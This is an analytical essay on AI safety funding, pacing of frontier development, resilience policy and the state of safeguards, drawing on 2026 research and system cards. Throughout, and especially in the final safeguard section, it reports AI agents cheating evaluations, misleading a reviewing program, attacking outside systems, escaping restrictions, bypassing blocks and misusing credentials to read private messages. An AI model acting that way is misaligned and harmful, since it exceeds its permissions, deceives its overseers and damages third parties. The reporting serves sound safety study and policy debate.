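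Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. Some of the team's core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But a second attempt at the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, although that agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better. An agent could also help safety researchers without being able to write a paper for a top conference, and the original authors found a few of the minor results interesting.

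The contrast with Anthropic's experiment supports Bowkis and colleagues' distinction. Claude Opus 4.8 did well when people had decided what success meant, and badly when it had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. Conceptual alignment research is largely the second kind of work.

### Researchers that may not be trustworthy

A scheming agent could do poor work on purpose. It might ignore a flaw in its successor, or recommend a training method that leaves its own hidden goal intact. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside to show that the plan can fail even without it. But the plan also requires people to know that the first agent is trustworthy before they use it to judge whether later ones are.

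Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases the agent submitted the same model again to try for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. The agents usually revealed such plans in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch. A more determined agent might hide its intentions, so a low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if agents aren't trying hard to avoid detection.

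The harm a dishonest agent could do also depends on the task. In an experiment with a hidden test and a separate scorer, the agent has to produce something that works or find a way to tamper with the score. In conceptual research, which agents currently do worst, it could argue well for a bad idea, and sabotage would be hardest to notice.

### Whether safety gains as much as capability

The tools that automate safety research can also automate capability research. An agent that trains a model to be more honest can train it to write better code if someone changes the benchmarks. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, as Kirgis and colleagues note. If automation speeds up both kinds of research, the gap between safety and capability may not narrow.

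Capability research may even gain more, because its results are easier to measure. A developer can train a model, score it and try again within hours. Chen and colleagues worry that the more serious alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, so that each test of a solution takes much longer. If agents can do a share $p$ of the work and do it $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

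$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

Suppose agents work ten times faster than people, and can do 80 percent of capability research but only half of safety research. Capability research would then go about 3.6 times faster and safety research about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed of safety research, because people would still have to do the other half. Better tests for alignment would raise the share of safety research that agents can do, so paying people to design those tests could be worth more than buying more agent time.

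A direct comparison would be better evidence than these assumed numbers. Researchers could collect finished safety and capability projects whose results came out after the agents' training ended, an approach Bowkis and colleagues propose for measuring what agents can do. Some teams would tackle the projects' research questions with agents and others without, and outside experts would check their answers against the known results. The safety projects would have to include difficult judgements, such as whether a body of evidence justifies releasing a model, and the total effort would include the time people spend checking the agents' work.

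Automation would help safety at least as much as capability if agents shortened the safety projects by at least the same factor as the capability projects, without more errors getting past the reviewers. The organisers could measure those errors by planting some in the agents' papers and counting how many the reviewers find, much as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Any new safeguards would also have to keep working on frontier models after further training. Neither of the Anthropic experiments included capability projects for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on one question related to safety and one from general machine learning, but the agents failed at both, so the result doesn't show which field would gain more.

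## The case for slowing capability to gain time

Some people who want more safety research doubt that any plausible budget would produce mature safeguards on the present schedule, so they also want to slow the research that makes AI systems more capable. Amodei (2026), who runs a frontier developer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

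Gan's model of a frontier developer gives one reason why money might not replace time. Gan assumes that half of a developer's usual progress on safety needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, which is normally 5 percent. With a share $s$, safety knowledge grows

$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

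times as fast as usual. Devoting every chip to safety raises the share twentyfold but makes learning only 2.7 times faster. Halving the danger from later models would then take about three months instead of eight, and a bigger budget couldn't shorten that further. These diminishing returns are an assumption, and very good automation might beat them. If they are roughly right, though, a developer that must halve the danger several times needs many months, however rich it is.

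### Stopping, pacing and slowing now

The strictest proposals would stop people from developing superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe, with no set end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international treaty to prevent anyone from building one. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

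Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough to align and protect each one, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gan notes that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause the training of anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks that made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He says two things convinced him in 2026 to support a slower pace: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

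In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Someone who thought it too early to slow down could still have signed, since the tools will take time to build.

Geoffrey Irving of Resolution thinks governments should slow development now, and that it would have been better to start earlier. In an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June 2026, he says the companies' alignment plans could work but that all their evidence comes from systems weaker than superintelligence. He expects models to change in important ways as they pass human level, and he doubts that good behaviour will carry over. At DeepMind, he helped train a model called Sparrow that had become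 fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems when the team taught it to write poetry as well.

Irving describes three levels of government action. Any government can strengthen its defences against biological and cyber attacks without waiting for others. Governments could also impose a pause of a few months when a company is about to train a very dangerous model. Developers could use the pause to move resources into safety and to use safer methods that run two to ten times slower. The most ambitious level is a treaty for a longer slowdown across several countries. He thinks the agreement of fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and national leaders, might be enough. But he says the company heads don't want to hear this, and will only consider slowing down together.

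These camps disagree about how much people can learn while development continues. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. Slowing to 50 doesn't help a driver who can't see the edge, so the driver has to stop. The comparison works if the driver can learn nothing along the way about where the edge is. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which he calls an almost endless "gold mine of insight". If Irving is right that this evidence stops being informative at about human level, slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to develop theory or experiments that apply above that level.

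Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, wants the benefits of AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that companies can build AI safely. The objection is fair, because the choice between slowing and stopping depends on whether they can.

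### What companies have paused

Companies had already begun to pause some of their work when Amodei wrote. OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News agencies reported OpenAI's September pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) covers the November decisions and quotes Amodei's announcement.

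| Company and month | What it paused | For how long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for deployment | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests |
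| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can flag misuse better | Worries about misuse |

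The pauses of August and September followed failures in the companies' own systems and gave their staff time to repair controls. They were not meant to give safety research across the field more time. Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to doing so, because Amodei says no incident caused it and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but six weeks is only about a ninth of one extra year. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

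Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's first essay, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to deploy what they develop, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public keeps outsiders from misusing it, but slows progress less than not training it, because the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

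Under its own rules, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, although safety researchers may use it at once. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would lead to a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

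The real delay would be shorter, because capability researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. In Gan's scenario, new capabilities would arrive a full year late only if developers did capability research with 21-month-old models. A wait of two or three months would therefore delay them by much less than a year.

### A risk limit and a deadline

A regulator who controls the pace of AI development would like to promise that the risk will stay low and that the delay won't let a rival take the lead. Gan asks when the regulator can make both promises if nobody knows how productive safety research is. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project.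 Other forecasters' estimates are much lower. The regulator limits the combined risk from three companies to about 5 percent a month and delays no capability by more than 12 months.

Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would bring catastrophe in about 11 days on average. That is a rate of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit of 0.0492. Safety research must therefore halve the danger

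$$\frac{\ln(2.82/0.0492)}{\ln 2} \approx 5.8$$

times. Each halving takes 2.9 months, which is where Gan's minimum of 17 months out of 30 comes from. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

This test is too generous because the developer also has to build the models. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research while its stock of compute grows fourfold. It can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

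Customers would get nothing for the 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value they could have had. Companies seem unlikely to volunteer for this. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers would lose about 4 percent under a gentler version with 7.5 months of learning.

Gan's productivity figure assumes that a pause would work, so none of this is evidence that it would. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict system of outside safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause. Anyone who doubts the original judgement has no reason to accept the 8 percent.

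The model is more useful for judging when to pause. In its scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Pausing for 12 months at the start and moving capability researchers' compute into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. The same kind of pause makes matters worse if it begins after about month 17, when the existing AI is already very dangerous and little later danger is left to reduce.

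Amodei's argument about the weak models of 2023 is a reason to wait for better ones to study. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge becomes outdated. Under these assumptions, the best time to start the pause moves to month nine, which leaves a 27 percent risk. Starting at once would still lower the risk to 30 percent, so pausing too early is a small mistake in this scenario. Pausing too late can be worse than not pausing at all.

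Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer then gets through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if rapid catch-up is especially dangerous.

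### Whether competitors would slow together

Gan's model includes rivals only as the reason for the deadline. Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can each speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop capability. Once either company's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at rate $\beta$.

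The outcome depends on the effective hazard $\lambda$, a single number for how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing:

- if $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the companies race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety lasts;
- if $\lambda$ lies between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, they may either race or pace;
- if $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

In one of their examples, $g$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both companies would do better if both paced, but a leader that slows for a while when its rival never does earns about 1.5 percent less than if it races. That small loss is enough to keep a company racing if it cares only about profit. It also helps explain Irving's complaint that company heads won't act alone.

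Safety funding can help even before the safeguards are mature. If it raised $g$ from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be stable with the hazard still at 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so they don't say what raising it would cost.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for $L$ months, it can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival notices. With $g$ at 0.5 and a six-month lag, the lead is three months of development at top speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators (outsiders with access like an employee's) could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Their result also shows that when a company holds back releases, rivals will know less about how far ahead it is, and may trust it less, unless evaluators can report what they see.

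Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei's first essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators. This is probably the most useful result of the pacing debate so far, although evaluators can't make a company slow down if it believes the risk is low. In the model, both companies know the true risk, but real companies may disagree about it, and the less worried one has the stronger reason to race.

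### What delay would cost

The strongest practical objection is that American companies could lose their lead over China if they slowed down for a year or two. Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown longer than that would give up the lead unless Chinese developers slowed too. He wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Export limits could lengthen the lead, but they also give China less reason to cooperate.

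Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Irving acknowledges the trade-off but thinks people would miss less than they expect. He says they have barely begun to use existing models well and would keep finding better uses for them even if all new training stopped for ten years. That is a good answer for office work and software, but a weaker one for patients whose treatment depends on a model nobody has trained yet.

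Stopping technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. If a technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until something safer replaces it, the total risk is about 18 percent over a 20-year wait, and about 10 percent if faster progress cuts the wait to 10 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster growth makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

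This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it doesn't apply directly to pacing. The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper considers speeding up every sector at once. Amodei would slow AI capability while safety research continues, which is a form of differential technological development. The argument counts against his plan mainly if people need stronger AI to reduce other dangers or to make AI itself safe.

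Others worry about who would control the pace. After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made the critics' argument that rules only large developers can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors, and that nothing in the plan keeps the regulators in check. Amodei's company would benefit from such rules. He could still be right about the danger, but his company's stake is a reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the rules.

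### Washington and Beijing

The two governments whose agreement matters most have both reacted badly to the idea of slowing AI down. President Trump has refused because he hopes the US will win the race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance.

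The United States and China are nonetheless talking about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. Axios reported that the two countries also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The hotline could help one government warn the other about a system that has escaped control, but it doesn't limit what either country trains. A pacing agreement would require inspections, which neither country has agreed to.

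### What funders could buy

Under this view, money for verification matters at least as much as money for safeguards. Because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, a ban on all AI research is the easiest pause to check, but it would also slow safety research. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow at half the usual speed if all compute went to customers during a pause, and at more than twice the usual speed if capability researchers' compute went to safety. Better ways to check what researchers are doing would let governments choose the second kind of pause.

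Evidence about how productive safety research is would also be valuable, because Gan's regulator can make both promises only after ruling out low productivity. Funders could pay for studies of how much particular safeguards reduce harmful behaviour and whether they still work on stronger models.

Diplomacy costs little compared with compute, but it depends on people whom governments trust. Irving found at Britain's AI Security Institute that other governments listened more when the institute presented findings from nonprofits such as METR alongside its own than they would have listened to the nonprofits alone. He thinks some safety researchers should leave AI companies for government or nonprofits, because the companies already have many people doing similar work. Funders could make the move to government easier by supplementing salaries where the law allows.

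Researchers also need to be ready to use a pause, so a funder who waits for governments to agree to one may miss much of the time gained. Some research results could affect whether a pause happens. If theorists at Resolution proved that a popular alignment method must fail on systems smarter than people, companies might drop it, and governments would have a stronger reason to slow AI development.

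## The case for building safeguards gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, don't think there is a single date by which safeguards for superintelligence must be ready. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, mostly by adapting methods that already work for other technologies.

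Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they see no useful sense in which an AI system would be more intelligent than people working with AI's help. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess. They worry about power, meaning the ability to change the world. They would rather keep AI systems from getting that much power than try to make powerful systems behave well, as alignment research does.

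### Invention, products and use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's decisions to use those products. Methods can improve quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let thousands of unreliable cars learn on public roads.

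Adoption adds further delay. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seems to have spread faster than personal computers did. About 40 percent of American adults took it up within two years, while computers reached 20 percent in three. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people use each technology, or for how much more a computer cost to try.

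Slow adoption gives people time to find mistakes while the stakes are low. Suppose an owner tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. The owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it to run a factory.

Safety also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so training it to refuse such requests either blocks honest users or misses dishonest ones. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they also stop fraudsters who write their own emails. Companies can likewise limit the damage from a badly aligned agent by giving it access only to what its task requires and making its actions easy to reverse.

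Yann LeCun doubts that superintelligence is close for a different reason. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His claim is about methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold however fast methods improved. If LeCun is right, safety researchers have more time, but some of what they learn from language models may not apply to the systems that replace those models. That would weaken the case for funding work on aligning superintelligence now, though people would still need protection from the models already in use.

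### Fire and electricity

Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, also points to older technologies. Fire destroyed cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Edison's station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Electricity became safer step by step as engineers added insulation and circuit breakers, Underwriters Laboratories began testing products independently, and the National Electrical Code set common standards.

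Zaremba thinks AI needs a similar mixture of research, institutions and rules, but he calls speed the "one critical difference". Societies had millennia to learn to live with fire and decades with electricity, and he expects them to have only years with AI. OpenAI's early staff thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba now considers alignment one part of the problem, though he keeps it central to the foundation's work.

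The history is more useful for deciding which institutions to build than for judging whether they will be ready. Those institutions would also need some changes for AI, because an AI system may recognise a test and behave better than usual, whereas a cable that passes a laboratory test will behave the same way in a house. An AI equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories would therefore need access to the models' internals and records of how they behave in use, in addition to running tests.

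### What the budget would favour

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that an extra dollar is likely to do more good in AI control than in alignment. Control means restricting what an AI system can do and catching it when it misbehaves, whatever its goals. They would spend some of the money on research, but they also want to turn known methods into usable tools and change how companies are run so that staff use those tools.

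Outside the AI companies, they favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The 2025 essay groups resilience measures into four kinds.

| Kind of measure | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | A free press, fairer labour markets | Still helps |
| Preparing for defence | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government | Still helps |
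| Defending against AI harms | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spreading access and authority | Open models, several competing regulators | Might make it harder to control |

Only the last row involves a serious gamble. Open models let small organisations defend themselves, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor would go ahead cautiously and prepare to change course if AI does not develop as they expect.

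Biosecurity and cyber defence would get much more money under this approach. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so funders can pay for stricter screening of orders to synthetic biology companies and better tracking of dangerous substances. They could also hire trusted experts to try to get past those checks with AI's help. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, recommends all of this. Zaremba would add protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which can work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

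The essay recommends using AI to look for cybersecurity weaknesses at schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which can't do this themselves. Earlier tools had already found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders coped because they could use the tools too.

More funding would also help research on actual incidents, which may cost little compared with model training. Narayanan and Kapoor say surprisingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, Azhar (2026) describes a precedent for building an institution after a failure. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. The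 response included a dedicated computer emergency team. Azhar considers the present problem harder because AI agents can search for weaknesses and act on what they find.

This approach also leads to a different way of setting budgets. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like Jones's because there are no similar past events, and no precise model, for estimating the probability of catastrophe. They prefer spending that is useful even if their assumptions are wrong. For example, better computer security protects a hospital from human hackers even if AI never threatens it.

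But resilience is hard for governments to build. Legislatures must fund it, agencies must work together, and thousands of local organisations must then improve their defences. The 2026 essay admits that the American government isn't good at this. Restricting AI companies can look easier, since a president may be able to do it alone.

The essay argues that restricting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, though the easier choice, would work badly. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The essay estimates that restrictions would delay the spread by a few months at most, and that governments would need increasingly intrusive rules to delay it longer. Those months could still be valuable if defenders used them well, so the essay allows for testing before release.

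### When a failure can't be repaired

People who survived a city fire could rebuild and write a stricter building code, but nobody could learn from the mistake if an AI system killed everyone or took control permanently. Even a small chance of this at each failure adds up over many failures. Suppose society needs 50 serious failures to learn how to manage AI. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being irreversible, the total risk is about 5 percent. At one in a hundred, it is about 39 percent. Gradual repair works only if the early failures are very unlikely to be irreversible and people learn enough from them to keep later ones from getting worse.

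Narayanan and Kapoor think early failures will be small because organisations test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. This argument is weakest on deception. The paperclip robot fails an easy test because it lacks common sense, but a scheming system could have enough common sense to pass every test until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can manage by inspecting a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect lies, and keeping several layers of defence outside the model. These are sensible research projects, but they are a form of safety research and would have to succeed before a scheming system had the chance to take power, so building safeguards gradually doesn't entirely remove the deadline.

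They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero, though they don't claim it is, and that more research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. If misalignment is similar, paying for alignment research now makes sense even for someone who expects reassuring results. Narayanan seems to agree that the work is worthwhile. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, he says existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people are researching them.

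### What 2026 changed

OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so slow adoption could not have prevented the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

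The May 2026 essay acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for adoption. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, while a criminal needs only a model and a target. Hospitals and power grid operators have to install new defences through the same slow procedures that delay AI's benefits. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to worry less about sudden job losses, but it can give attackers an advantage.

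The economic part of the argument has held up better. Derek Thompson, an American writer who thinks AI's risks may justify extraordinary government action, agreed in 2026 that AI's effects on work looked normal so far. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't contradict this, because the theory allows for methods to improve much faster than the economy changes.

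Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their prediction that problems will appear early. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, covered their tracks badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. That is fair, although the warning wasn't immediate. Hugging Face's systems were compromised between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns in the same article that similar failures could easily occur in financial markets, where a delay of several days might be much more costly. Public evidence is also biased towards incompetent agents, because undetected incidents go unreported.

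The larger disagreement is about AI research done by AI. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. The original essay predicted that AI research would be automated gradually. Amodei considers the early signs of self-improvement serious enough to justify slowing down, while Kapoor has helped to show that agents still do badly on open-ended research questions. A critic accepts in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may be gradual at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal. In its early years, a gradual technology could look much like an explosive one.

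That critic nonetheless thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because strong defences matter more when a technology is dangerous. People who disagree about superintelligence can still agree to fund much of the same defensive work.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. These harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, so an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can make them worse.

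Others think extinction gets too much attention. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* calls talk of extinction a "grandiose distraction" from many lesser disasters that deserve concern. A legal reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't apply to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan argues that public institutions have managed powerful technologies before, including railroads and nuclear energy. She wants officials to hold AI companies to existing laws on defective products and negligence, and Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Those measures could reduce both present and extreme risks, so a larger enforcement budget wouldn't have to favour one over the other.

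Whether money for extreme risks displaces work on present harms depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with it. Displacement is most direct within a fixed budget, such as that of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, where a larger grant for model safety leaves less for research on young people.

Across the whole field, the evidence for displacement is weaker. The field's few large donors care particularly about catastrophe, and if they lost interest in AI safety they might give to global health or keep the money. Britain's October 2026 Budget increased funding for the AI Security Institute, biological protection and cyber defence, though the last two might have received even more without the institute. Better evidence would come from tracking a funder's grants for work on present harms before and after it took up extreme risks, and comparing them with grants from similar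 funders that never did.

A separate question is whether debate over catastrophic risks draws political attention away from present harms. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. That same year, California fought over a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Legislators could evidently work on AI during that dispute, but we can't tell from the count how many bills dealt with present harms, or how many more might have passed without the dispute.

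## How mature the safeguards are

How much to spend on safety research, and whether to slow down for it, depends partly on how good today's safeguards are. Much of the best public evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and several outside groups tested. None of the seven families of safeguard in the table has passed all three stages of maturity, which are working on paper or on small models, working on the most capable systems, and being in use at every frontier developer.

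| Safeguard | On paper or small models | On the most capable systems | At every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | Works | Usually works, but fails in some new situations | Yes, in some form |
| Protection against misuse | Works | Slows experts down by hours | Very uneven |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Works | Works if the model does its best | Common, but mostly voluntary |
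| Inspection of internal workings | Works for narrow tasks | Spots harmful content, but can't reliably detect deception | No |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Works | Catches most misbehaviour, but is getting weaker | No |
| Containment and security | Long-established practice | Failed several times in 2026 | Uneven |
| Safety cases | Established in other industries | Only partial cases so far | No |

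### Training models to behave as intended

OpenAI trains its models on worked examples of how its written principles apply in real situations, and penalises them for cheating or acting without permission. The models then have to apply those lessons in situations their training didn't cover. OpenAI built several new tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra to check whether Astra could do this. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks. Apollo Research ran the last test and OpenAI ran the others.

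| What the model does wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or bypasses an action that a safety program has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits server when its own task is nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes unwanted outcomes in office software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research project | 36% | 0.17% |

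These are large improvements for one generation, but rare failures add up over many tasks. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks and had a monitor look for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

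Britain's AI Security Institute got a more worrying result, reported in OpenAI's system card, when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. In some runs it invented identities to win software developers' trust and get them to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test with the off-limits server also relied on an unstated limit. Astra respected that limit every time, but its good behaviour didn't carry over to the institute's fairly similar exercises.

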